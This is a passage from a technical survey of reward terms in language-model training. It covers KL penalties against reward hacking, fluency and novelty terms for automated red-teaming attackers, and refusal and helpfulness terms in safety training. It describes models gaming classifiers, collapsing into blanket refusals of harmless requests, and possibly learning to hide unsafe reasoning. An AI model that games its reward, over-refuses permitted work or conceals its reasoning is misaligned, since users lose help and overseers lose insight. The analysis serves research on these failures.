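With a correlation of 0.9 and χ² of 100, the proxy reward must rise by more than 4.4 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement. A policy that maximises the proxy reward minus a suitable multiple of √χ² therefore also maximises a lower bound on its true gain. However, developers have to estimate the correlation, and the bound may never rise above zero.

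In a test with language models, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81, and the best χ² penalty reached 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs. χ² had clearer advantages in giving more consistent results and working over a wider range of penalty weights.

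For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing both the situations a policy reaches and its individual actions with those of the reference model. In their simulation of insulin dosing, small changes in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels.

### Exploits that the reference model already writes

Both penalties depend on how rare a behavior is in the reference model, so they do little to prevent an exploit that is already common. Suppose the reference model refuses a fifth of borderline requests, and a safety classifier gives refusals 1.0 and helpful answers 0.9. Under a KL penalty, refusals become the majority once β falls below 0.1/log 4, again about 0.072. At that weight, the one-in-a-million exploit needed an advantage of a full point to become the majority, ten times what refusal needs. A model that refuses every time has a KL divergence of only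 1.6 from the reference model.

If the grader only passes or fails answers, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of every passing answer to a prompt by the same factor. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that the share of passing answers that are wrong therefore stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

Actual training departs from this ideal. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training reduced that share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64, the share after training averaged 16%, though it ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten runs. With the learning rate tripled, the share rose in all ten runs, by an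 average of 60 percentage points.

The difference arises because all the problems share the model's parameters. Training on a problem where an answer is accepted makes that answer more likely on the other problems, and training on one where it is rejected makes it less likely. Blanket refusals pass a safety classifier on every prompt, so training on each prompt makes them more likely on the others.

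A real policy may also be unable to represent the ideal mix of passing answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β can then push the policy towards a few passing answers, even though the penalty is meant to preserve the reference model's variety.

### Useful changes that the penalty blocks

If a good answer and an exploit have the same score and the same probability under the reference model, the optimal policy is equally likely to produce either. A penalty strong enough to suppress the exploit therefore also suppresses the good answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* argues that penalizing divergence from a reference model requires either a good reference model or a good reward. Otherwise, a strong penalty keeps the policy close to a poor reference model, and a weak one allows the policy to exploit the reward.

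In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% under the rule-based reward. They note that some recent models, including GLM-4.5, were trained on rewards of this kind without the penalty.

Xu and colleagues made their reward model more conservative by retraining it to give lower scores to the outputs it would have picked as the best of 64, while still matching human preferences. A KL penalty again lowered the win rate. The policy won 36.0% of comparisons with the penalty, at a KL divergence of 11.6, and 40.8% without it, at a divergence of 114. The higher win rate is about the same as the ordinary reward model produced with a penalty, but the policy ended up roughly twelve times as far from the reference model.

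## Fluency and novelty terms in automated red-teaming

A red-teaming attacker that earns reward only for harmful replies often stops writing ordinary language. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to how toxicity classifiers score text unlike their training data. Gibberish gets scores of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, more or less at random. Such scores are too low to count as successful attacks, but early in training they may be the best the attacker gets. If its ordinary prompts draw refusals that score 0.01, a string of random characters that scores 0.25 earns the highest reward in the batch, and training makes such strings more common.

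The problem is worse for attackers meant to find many different attacks. Kwon and colleagues train theirs as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. A prompt that scores 0.8 should appear four times as often as one that scores 0.2. This discourages the attacker from repeating a single prompt, but it also gives some probability to every string with a small positive score, and most possible strings are gibberish. Suppose 1,000 real attacks score 0.9 and a million gibberish strings score 0.25. The total reward is 900 for the real attacks and 250,000 for the gibberish, so an attacker that learned its task perfectly would write a real attack only about 0.4% of the time.

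### The prompt and the reply

Fluency terms usually score the attacker's prompt, while the harm score depends on the target's reply. Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed test questions because these represent failures that users might encounter. A fluency term favors such questions but does not check the reply.

Classifiers also differ in how much of the exchange they take as input. Hong and colleagues scored the reply alone, while Perez and colleagues scored it with the question, after finding that classifiers without the conversation history were inaccurate. Llama Guard 3, which Kwon and colleagues used, also takes both the prompt and the reply. Context helps a classifier interpret a short reply, but it may let a strange prompt raise the score even when the target has only asked what the user meant.

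### A KL penalty on the attacker

Perez and colleagues kept their attacker close to ordinary language with a KL penalty. Training minimised

α × KL penalty + (1 − α) × reinforcement learning loss,

with α set to 0.3, 0.35 or 0.4. The reference model was the attacker before reinforcement learning, which they had already fine-tuned on questions that drew offensive replies. If the classifier gave a reply a probability *p* of being offensive, the reward was −log(1 − *p*). Any output without a question mark earned −3.

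This reward reduces the incentive to settle for weak scores. A reply with *p* = 0.9 gets 2.30 and one with *p* = 0.25 gets 0.29, a ratio of 8, compared with 3.6 if the reward were *p* itself. But the reward has no upper limit, so any reply that the classifier wrongly flags with high confidence also gets a large reward.

With the weakest penalty, the attacker drew offensive replies from the target more than 40% of the time, compared with 3.7% for an attacker with no special training. However, 78% of its questions contained the same harmless word, so it had collapsed to a fluent pattern rather than gibberish. Its starting point probably helped it avoid gibberish, because an attacker that already succeeds fairly often has less to gain from the small scores that gibberish receives.

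The KL penalty also differs between kinds of collapse. If 1% of the reference model's questions contained the word, raising that share to 78% would require a KL divergence of only about 3.1. Always writing a gibberish string of ten tokens, each with a log-probability of −10, would require a divergence of 100. A KL penalty can therefore heavily penalize gibberish while still allowing the attacker to repeat a theme.

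A stronger penalty restores variety but reduces success. With the penalty weight α at 0.4, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those written by paid human adversaries. Hong and colleagues tried several penalty weights in their own experiments and found none that matched their novelty-based method on both variety and success.

In a GFlowNet, the usual equivalent of the penalty is to multiply the reward by the prompt's probability under the reference model. Kwon and colleagues object that this distorts the distribution the attacker should learn. Every additional token lowers the product, so the attacker favours short, predictable prompts. Ten extra tokens with a log-probability of −2 each reduce the reward by a factor of about 500 million, more than any difference in toxicity could offset.

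### Thresholds and the Min-K statistic

A threshold avoids that distortion. The developers add up the log-probabilities of a prompt's tokens under the reference model and withhold the reward if the total falls below a limit, such as −150. Every prompt above the limit keeps its full reward, however predictable it is.

The total still depends on length. At an average of −2 per token, a limit of −150 allows 75 tokens of ordinary prose, while a short burst of gibberish might pass. It also ignores how the improbability is spread over the prompt. Consider two prompts with these token log-probabilities:

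- Prompt A: −2, −2, −3, −2, −3
- Prompt B: −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −10

Both add up to −12, although A is ordinary throughout and B contains one very unlikely token. Kwon and colleagues separate such cases with the *Min-K* statistic, which earlier researchers had used to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. It averages only the *k* least likely tokens:

*M*_k(*y*) = (1/*k*) × sum of log π_ref(*y*_w | *y*_<w) over the *k* least likely tokens.

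π_ref(*y*_w | *y*_<w) is the reference model's probability for token *w*, given the tokens before it. The reward is the toxicity score if *M*_k is at or above a threshold, and zero otherwise. The table also includes a gibberish prompt, C, with log-probabilities −9, −11, −10, −8 and −12.

| Prompt | Total | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary throughout | −12 | −3 | −3 | −2.67 | −2.4 |
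| B, one very unlikely token | −12 | −10 | −5.25 | −3.67 | −2.4 |
| C, gibberish | −50 | −12 | −11.5 | −11 | −10 |

With a threshold of −4, prompt B fails at *k* = 2 and passes at *k* = 3, while C fails at every *k*. The larger *k* gives the right result if B's unlikely token is a rare surname in a normal sentence, and the smaller *k* does if the token is a fragment of junk. The statistic cannot distinguish these cases, so the developers' choice of *k* sets how many odd tokens they will tolerate. At *k* = 5 the average covers the whole prompt, and A and B again have the same average.

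Kwon and colleagues chose *k* = 7. In their sample prompts, attackers trained with *k* = 1 or 4 avoided proper nouns and other unlikely words altogether. A threshold of around −10 gave the best balance between success and variety. At −20 or below, the attacker found no successful prompts, much like an attacker with no fluency term. This is plausible because tokens picked at random from their models' vocabulary of roughly 150,000 would have an average log-probability of about −12 or lower, so a limit of −20 would reject too little.

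A gate like this cannot guide an attacker that writes only gibberish, but Kwon and colleagues had first fine-tuned their attacker on existing collections of harmful requests.

### What the fluency terms achieved

The researchers compared these options under two ways of training a GFlowNet. Both aim for π(*y*) = *R*(*y*)/*Z*, where *R*(*y*) is a prompt's reward and *Z* is the total reward of all possible prompts. *Trajectory balance* minimises

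(log *Z* + log π(*y*) − log *R*(*y*))²

and has to learn an estimate of *Z* during training, which can make training unstable. *Contrastive trajectory balance* compares two prompts and minimises

(log(π(*y*₁)/π(*y*₂)) − log(*R*(*y*₁)/*R*(*y*₂)))²,

from which *Z* cancels out.

In the standard test, each trained attacker wrote 1,024 prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. A prompt succeeded if the Llama Guard 3 scores of five replies to it averaged above 0.5. The researchers then grouped successful prompts with similar meanings and counted each group as one unique attack.

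| Reward | Unique attacks, trajectory balance | Unique attacks, contrastive version |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplied by the reference model's probability | 14 | 20 |
| With a threshold on total log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| With a Min-K threshold | 67 | 108 |

The zeros occur because gibberish that scores 0.25 earns a reward in training but falls short of the 0.5 needed to count as a successful attack. The attackers had therefore exploited the reward without inflating the final measurement.

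Most of the improvement came from replacing the reference-model factor with a threshold. Min-K then added 30 unique attacks under the contrastive objective but only 2 under the other objective. The gain of 2 is too small to interpret without repeated runs. The complete method also excludes pairs of prompts whose rewards are nearly equal. It averaged 134 unique attacks over three runs, with a standard deviation of 13 and a success rate of 92.6%.

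Llama Guard 3 provided the reward and was also used to measure the success rate, so these figures could reflect its errors. An appendix rescores the complete methods with ShieldGemma-9B, a classifier from a different developer. Under this classifier, Stable-GFlowNet's success rate was 93.6%, and its count of unique attacks fell from 134 to 107. This is good evidence that errors peculiar to Llama Guard don't explain the results, although the two classifiers may share some errors. The appendix does not rescore the comparison of fluency terms.

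In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the target to refuse the attacks that Stable-GFlowNet had found, then attacked it again with the same method. The success rate fell from 92.6% to 0.75%, which suggests that the prompts alone were not enough to trigger the classifier.

### Rewarding novelty

A fluent attacker can still write the same prompt repeatedly. In experiments by Kwon and colleagues, an attacker trained with the standard method PPO succeeded 91.7% of the time but produced only three unique attacks. Novelty terms are meant to prevent this by lowering the reward for prompts that resemble earlier ones.

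The curiosity-driven attacker of Hong and colleagues maximises the average of

*R*(*y*) − β log(π(*x*)/π_ref(*x*)) − λ log π(*x*) + *B*_words(*x*) + *B*_meaning(*x*),

where *x* is the attacker's prompt and *y* is the target's reply.

- *R*(*y*) is a classifier's estimate of how toxic the reply is.
- The KL penalty, with β = 0.001, keeps the attacker close to GPT-2, the model it started from.
- The entropy bonus, −λ log π(*x*) with λ = 0.01, favours prompts to which the attacker itself gives a low probability.
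- *B*_words penalises word sequences that the prompt shares with earlier prompts, measured by a score called SelfBLEU.
- *B*_meaning penalises similarity in meaning to earlier prompts, measured by a model that represents sentences as lists of numbers called embeddings.

The last two terms have a weight of 1. In tests on continuing film reviews, the entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety in meaning but not in wording. The SelfBLEU reward increased both, and all three additions together produced the most varied prompts.

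The entropy bonus works against the KL penalty. If the other rewards stay fixed, the ideal attacker gives each prompt a probability proportional to

π_ref(*x*)^(β/(β + λ)) × exp(other rewards/(β + λ)).

With these weights, the KL penalty offers almost no protection against gibberish. The exponent on the reference probability is 1/11, so if GPT-2 assigns one string a millionth of the probability it assigns another, the ideal attacker will write it only 3.5 times less often when the two strings' other rewards are equal.

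The novelty terms make the problem worse. A new string of random characters shares no word sequences with earlier prompts, so it always gets the maximum SelfBLEU reward, while an ordinary question loses some reward because it repeats common phrases.

For targets that follow instructions, Hong and colleagues therefore added a gibberish penalty, described in an appendix. A public classifier estimates the probability that the attacker's prompt is gibberish, and this probability is subtracted from the reward. The classifier's examples of gibberish range from random characters to ungrammatical sentences. A prompt with a gibberish probability of 1 loses a full point, far more than the 0.2 or 0.3 that gibberish might receive for toxicity, though large novelty rewards could still make up the difference.

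Attackers easily learned to avoid this penalty. Most of their prompts were readable, but some broke off mid-sentence. The target, Dolly, tended to continue these fragments instead of answering them, which the attackers exploited. Whether to count these prompts as valid attacks depends on what the test is for, since users sometimes send unfinished sentences.

The effect of a novelty term, like that of a fluency term, depends on which text it scores. Hong and colleagues compared their attacker with one rewarded for drawing varied replies from the target. The second attacker's prompts remained repetitive, because asking the same question many times can produce many different answers.

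### Several attempts at the same goal

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI sought variety in both the attack goals and the attempts at each goal. A language model first generates many different goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for grading success. During training, the attacker makes five attempts at each goal. After each attempt, it is told whether the attack succeeded and asked for a different attack.

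The reward for an attempt is a product:

attack success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × length factor.

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt and keeps the attacker near its assigned goal. The difference term applies to later attempts. The length factor never falls below 0.5, so a long prompt loses at most half its reward. Beutel and colleagues found that multiplication was the most effective way to stop the attacker from giving up on one of the aims.

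The novelty term compares each attempt with the most similar earlier attempt at the same goal, not with an average over all of them. It first removes the directions that describe the attack goals from each prompt's embedding. Two prompts that use the same template for different crimes then count as similar, while two tactics for the same crime count as different.

The table shows the results of attacking GPT-4 Turbo. Variety is based on embeddings, and higher values mean more varied prompts. The last column uses the yes-or-no question for each goal.

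| Attacker | Variety | Variety of style | Success by OpenAI Moderation | Success at the stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% | not reported |
| Trained on OpenAI Moderation score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| Generated goals, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| Generated goals, five attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
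| Same, rewarded for variety of style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

The multi-step attackers have high success by the Moderation score and far more variety than plain reinforcement learning, but they almost always fail at their own goals. The likely cause is the primary score, which averages the Moderation score with the answer to the goal's question. An attacker can collect half the available reward by triggering Moderation and ignoring the goal, and Beutel and colleagues observed that theirs often did. The product of four terms could not prevent this, because a high Moderation score makes up for a missed goal within one of those terms. Multiplying the two success scores instead of averaging them, an option the paper mentions, would have removed the reward for attacks that missed their goal completely.

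Prompt injection is a cleaner test because success depends only on the goal's question. The attacker rewarded for stylistic variety succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained model.

### Variety that exists only in the score

An attacker can raise a novelty score without finding a new weakness, through padding or other means. Beutel and colleagues report that prompts from the curiosity-driven attacker looked fairly uniform to people, even though their diversity scores seemed high.

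Their own style measure has a related flaw. In one printed sequence of prompts, the attacker tries to make the target answer a question about Australia. The tenth prompt differs from the first mainly because it is a command instead of a question and ends with a slangy exclamation. An embedding model can register these changes as a new style, although both prompts test the same weakness in the target.

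Standardising the difference term within each batch also hides repetition. The term rewards an attempt for being more different than the others in its batch, without requiring any fixed amount of difference. An attempt of average novelty receives about 0.5, so if every attempt copied its predecessor, all of them would be average and would still receive 0.5.

A count of groups of similar prompts is harder to inflate by padding, but it depends on how the prompts are grouped. For a single Stable-GFlowNet run with 976 successful prompts, three clustering methods produced 107, 81 and 88 groups. The printed examples suggest that even separate groups can be similar, since most ask for a humorous slogan or name for something illegal. Stable-GFlowNet's average embedding diversity was 0.48, while a rival attacker with a success rate of only 7% reached 0.80. A large number of unique attacks can therefore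 be successful variations on a few templates.

Training a defence on the attacks gives more convincing evidence of their variety. When Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned the target on attacks from an ordinary GFlowNet, Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 22.5% of the time. After they fine-tuned it on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks instead, the ordinary GFlowNet succeeded only 0.03% of the time. An attacker that only reworded attacks on one weakness would be unlikely to produce such a one-sided result. The test still relies on Llama Guard to decide which attacks succeeded.

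### Fluent text that scores well by mistake

Fluency and novelty terms cannot help when the classifier flags a harmless reply to an ordinary, original question. This may have happened when Hong and colleagues attacked a chat version of Llama 2. They report finding 196 prompts that drew toxic replies, and the main text includes four of them, all readable questions on different subjects.

The highest-scoring reply, at 94%, told the user that becoming a doctor was not realistic for a language model. Another, at 85%, denied that a child can do anything for a parent, and a third, at 51%, denied that college football is real. These three replies are foolish but not toxic. The fourth, at 88%, denied that a Chinese cook could have done anything important in life, which is arguably demeaning. Four examples are too few to show how many of the 196 were errors, but the researchers presumably chose them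 to illustrate success.

The total of 196 is also small compared with the number of attempts. The researchers' other instruction-following experiments generated 40,000 prompts. If this one did too, the total is about 0.5% of its prompts, and a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 200 harmless replies would flag about that many even if every reply were harmless.

The researchers also asked 16 people to provoke toxic replies from the same model. None of their 100 prompts drew a reply that scored above 0.5, which the paper presents as a sign that automated red-teaming is strong. But at a success rate of 0.5%, 100 attempts would all fail about 61% of the time. Also, the people were trying to provoke replies that were actually toxic, while the trained attacker could earn the same reward with replies the classifier misjudged.

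Perez and colleagues had anticipated this problem and advised using a classifier with many false positives only to pick out candidates, which other classifiers or people then check. But this advice concerns the final results, and an attacker trained against such a classifier will already have learned from its errors during training.

Fluency measures also miss much of the text designed to deceive a grader. Many detectors use *perplexity*, the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. Prompts A and B above both have a perplexity of about 11, although only B contains an odd token. Perplexity detected short deceptive phrases moderately well in work by Raina and colleagues, with F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.82, according to a survey of attacks on LLM judges by Al Masoud and colleagues. In a study by Shi and colleagues, three detectors, two based on perplexity, missed between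 40% and 100% of attacks. The program that wrote those attacks optimised for both natural wording and a favourable judgment, as a red-teaming attacker does when its reward includes a fluency term.

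## Helpfulness and refusal terms in safety training

A model that refuses every request gets full marks from a safety classifier, and the classifier is correct to label those refusals safe. Refusing is also easier to learn than answering well, because the same sentence works for every prompt, while a safe and useful answer has to fit the question.

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about safety. Their early runs used only harmful prompts. An answer earned the full reward of 1 if OpenAI's Moderation service scored it below 0.1 for every type of harm, so a blank or irrelevant reply would earn as much as a careful explanation. The reward soon stopped rising, the responses became much shorter, and the model started refusing harmless requests too.

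### Qwen3Guard's two rewards

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* measures the problem and one remedy. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, with Qwen3Guard as the grader. All the training prompts were harmful requests, some disguised. They sampled eight answers to each prompt from the original model and dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. This left 6,700 prompts for direct answers and 13,700 for answers with reasoning.

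The *guard-only* reward is 1 if Qwen3Guard labels both the reasoning and the answer "safe", and 0 otherwise. The label "controversial" earns 0. The *hybrid* reward adds a helpfulness score *w* from a learned reward model called WorldPM:

- min(−10, *w*) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
- min(−5, *w*) if the answer is a refusal
- *w* in all other cases

An unsafe answer cannot score above −10, and a refusal cannot score above −5. These caps rank useful answers first only when their WorldPM score, *w*, is above −5. For example, a safe answer with a WorldPM score of −7 would rank below most refusals.

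Training used GSPO, a variant of GRPO. Suppose a group of eight contains five refusals, two harmful answers and one safe, useful answer with a *w* of 2.

| Answer | Number | Guard-only reward | Advantage | Hybrid reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5 | 1 | 0.58 | −5 | 0.11 |
| Harmful answer | 2 | 0 | −1.73 | −10 | −1.32 |
| Safe, useful answer | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 2 | 2.11 |

The guard-only reward gives refusals and the useful answer the same score, and there are five times as many refusals. Once the harmful answers disappear, every answer scores 1, so every advantage is zero and nothing moves the policy away from refusing. The hybrid reward still makes a useful answer more likely relative to the refusals.

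The researchers tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. Neither judge in the table contributed to the reward. The last column gives the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness.

| Model | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refusals, by WildGuard | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, original | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Direct answers, guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
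| Direct answers, hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| With reasoning, original | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| With reasoning, guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
| With reasoning, hybrid | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

The test set has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so a model that refused only the harmful ones would have a refusal rate of 90.5%. If the reported rates cover the whole test set, the guard-only model that answered directly must have refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts. Its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Its competition mathematics score only went from 19.1% to 19.5%, presumably because mathematics problems don't resemble harmful requests.

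The hybrid model refused less often than the original, although nine in ten test prompts were harmful. It had mostly learned to give harmless answers to harmful requests. A policy could also lower its measured refusal rate by declining in words that the refusal classifier misses, but WildGuard's separate count makes this explanation less likely.

Both rewards apply to the reasoning as well as the answer. Under the hybrid reward, a harmless answer scores at most −10 if the reasoning before it is unsafe, which may teach a model to hide its unsafe reasoning.

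### When held-out judges disagree

WildGuard rated 98.1% of the hybrid model's direct answers safe, while Qwen3-235B, a large general model, rated only 86.5% safe. Part of this gap reflects different standards, because the two judges' ratings were already 17 points apart on the original model. Their ratings nearly match on the guard-only model, since there is little room for disagreement about whether a plain refusal is safe.

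Before the policy's training, Qwen3-235B flagged 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as WildGuard. Afterwards, it flagged 7 times as many. Training could have removed the harmful answers that safety classifiers recognise and left the ones they miss. The policy could also have replaced plainly harmful answers with borderline ones, which only a strict judge would reject.

Even by the stricter standard, the figures don't show exploitation, in the sense of an increase in wrongly rewarded outputs. The gap between the judges shrank from 17.2 to 11.6 points, which suggests that answers passed only by WildGuard became rarer, but these answers make up most of the remaining failures. Human labels for a sample of them would show which judge is right, but the report gives none.

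The judge, Qwen3-235B, is also not fully independent of the grader, Qwen3Guard, because an earlier version of Qwen3-235B helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. The two may share some errors, so the true safety rate could be below 86.5%.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a different formula for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward as

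*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. Two reward models score the final answer only, not the reasoning. A severe violation of the content policy gets an *s* of 0, a minor one gets something in between, and a fully compliant answer gets 1. An answer can earn a high *h* directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

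Suppose a bare refusal has a helpfulness (*h*) of 0.1 and a refusal with good alternatives has 0.6. Both are fully safe, so they earn 0.1 and 0.6. A complete answer to a dangerous request earns 0, however helpful it is. A partial answer with a minor violation might have a helpfulness of 0.8 and a safety score (*s*) of 0.5, so it would earn 0.4. The formula therefore rewards a minor violation more than a bare refusal, but less than a refusal with good alternatives.

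Earlier OpenAI models learned to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. In one example, o3 answered a neutrally worded request with full technical details for igniting fireworks from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information. GPT-5 declined to give the figures for the neutral request, pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

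Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one trained to refuse and one trained with the new method. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, although these two models differ in many other ways. An automated grader scored answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled comparison, the model trained with the new method was safer on *dual-use* requests, where the user's intent is unclear, and about equally safe on the rest. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones.

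On malicious requests, the new method raised the helpfulness of safe answers by more than 1 point on a scale of 1 to 4. The scale partly guarantees this result, because it gives a bare refusal 1, safety advice 2 and suitable alternatives 3, and training rewards the same things. As a more independent check, human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's policy.

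| | Refusal training | New method | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Rated more helpful than the paired model | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the new method did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, and Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor. A reward that tolerates minor violations could produce this pattern. But the new method also changed the examples used for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the formula.

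### Adding harmless requests

Another remedy is to reward the model for answering harmless requests during training. Kim and colleagues kept their safety reward for harmful prompts and used a learned reward model to score answers to harmless ones. As they raised the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%, the model became safer but refused more and reasoned less. Including harmless requests that sound dangerous reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

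Two related projects have an attacker rewrite the requests during training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains two separate models in alternation. The attacker disguises harmful requests and makes harmless ones look suspicious, and it earns reward if the defender answers a harmful request harmfully or refuses a harmless one.

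Both projects prove that, in an idealised version of the game, a defender at equilibrium responds safely to every prompt. The proofs rely on the defender always being able to refuse, so a defender that gave harmful answers could do better by refusing. They therefore do not rule out excessive refusal. Preventing it depends on the *refusal term*, which rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and penalises the reverse.

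MAGIC gives the defender +1 for a safe answer and −1 for an unsafe one, and the refusal term adds or subtracts 0.5. The table compares these rewards with the earlier ones.

| Request and answer | Guard-only | Hybrid | *h* × *s* | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, bare refusal | 1 | at most −5 | low | 1.5 |
| Harmful request, safe answer that does not refuse | 1 | *w* | up to 1 | 0.5 |
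| Harmful request, seriously harmful answer | 0 | at most −10 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Harmless request, bare refusal | 1 | at most −5 | low | 0.5 |
| Harmless request, good answer | 1 | *w* | up to 1 | 1.5 |

MAGIC rewards a bare refusal of a harmful request more than a safe answer that redirects the user, while the hybrid and OpenAI rewards are higher for the redirecting answer.

MAGIC's weights also favour caution when the model cannot tell whether a request is harmful. Suppose a share *q* of the requests that look alike to the defender are harmful, and that answering those would produce a harmful answer. If the weights of the harm and refusal terms are *a* and *b*, refusing earns more on average when

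*q* > *b* / (*a* + 2*b*).

With MAGIC's weights, the threshold is 0.25, so refusing gives a higher average reward even when nearly three quarters of such requests are harmless. With no refusal term, the threshold is zero. Increasing *b* raises the threshold towards one half but never above it.

The refusal term lets the attacker cheat in a new way, by changing what a request means. In MAGIC's formula, the original request determines whether a refusal is correct. If the attacker rewrites a harmful request as a harmless one and the defender answers it, the defender receives 0.5 instead of the 1.5 for a correct refusal, and the attacker gains the difference. MAGIC instructs the attacker to keep the meaning, but its reward doesn't enforce this. Self-RedTeam uses a classifier to label the rewritten request, and a *faithfulness term* penalises the attacker if the label differs from the original.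 When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender, the share of faithful rewrites still dropped to about 60%.

### What the ablations show

Neither project tested removing only the refusal term or only the faithfulness term, so their separate contributions are unknown. Wen and colleagues did remove or weaken the attacker. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B then answered two kinds of harmless request.

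| Training | Harmless requests written like attacks | Plain requests that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| No attacker, plainly worded requests only | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Attacker that does not learn | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Learning attacker without prior fine-tuning | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full method | 96.8% | 94.5% |

When trained without an attacker, the model learned to answer plain requests but refused half of the harmless ones that resembled attacks. Its training had included harmless requests, but none in this form. A refusal term therefore seems to prevent excessive refusal mainly on the kinds of prompts included in training. The full method restored compliance but made the model somewhat less safe. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 19.8% of disguised harmful requests. The model trained without an attacker had a lower rate, although the paper lists it as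 12.7% in one table and 2.4% in another.

Results are inconsistent for the *format term*, which rewards a model for separating hidden reasoning from its answer. Both projects apply it to the attacker. When Wen and colleagues also applied it to the defender, compliance with plain requests that sound dangerous fell from 94.5% to 70.0% (the appendix gives 65.2%). Liu and colleagues found a difference of about 1 point on the same Qwen model. On Llama 3.1, hidden reasoning raised compliance with harmless requests written like attacks from 52.8% to 85.2%, and adding ordinary fine-tuning examples raised it to 93.6%.

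A low refusal rate doesn't guarantee good answers. After self-play with hidden reasoning, Qwen2.5-14B still answered over 95% of harmless requests in both tests, but its win rate on a general test of instruction following fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. The refusal term measures only whether the model answered, so it could not reflect this decline. Fine-tuning examples brought the win rate back up to 38.1%.

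### Do the safety gains depend on the grader?

MAGIC used Qwen3Guard as both the grader and the main judge. Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge answers to 320 plain harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model | By Qwen3Guard | By GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |
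| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.4% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B with Self-RedTeam | 0.6% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B with MAGIC | 0.6% | 6.3% |

The gap between Qwen3Guard's and GPT-4o's scores seems to come from errors that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard share, or from a stricter standard in GPT-4o, rather than from exploitation of Qwen3Guard alone. On the 7B model, the two judges agreed before training and differed by 11.5 points after MAGIC, which is consistent with exploitation of Qwen3Guard. But the gap was even larger after Self-RedTeam, which normally trains against WildGuard, and the judges already disagreed about the 14B model before training. The evaluation also cut answers to 512 tokens before Qwen3Guard scored them, which could hide harm in a long answer. By GPT-4o's scores, both methods still made both models safer, though by much less than Qwen3Guard's scores suggest.

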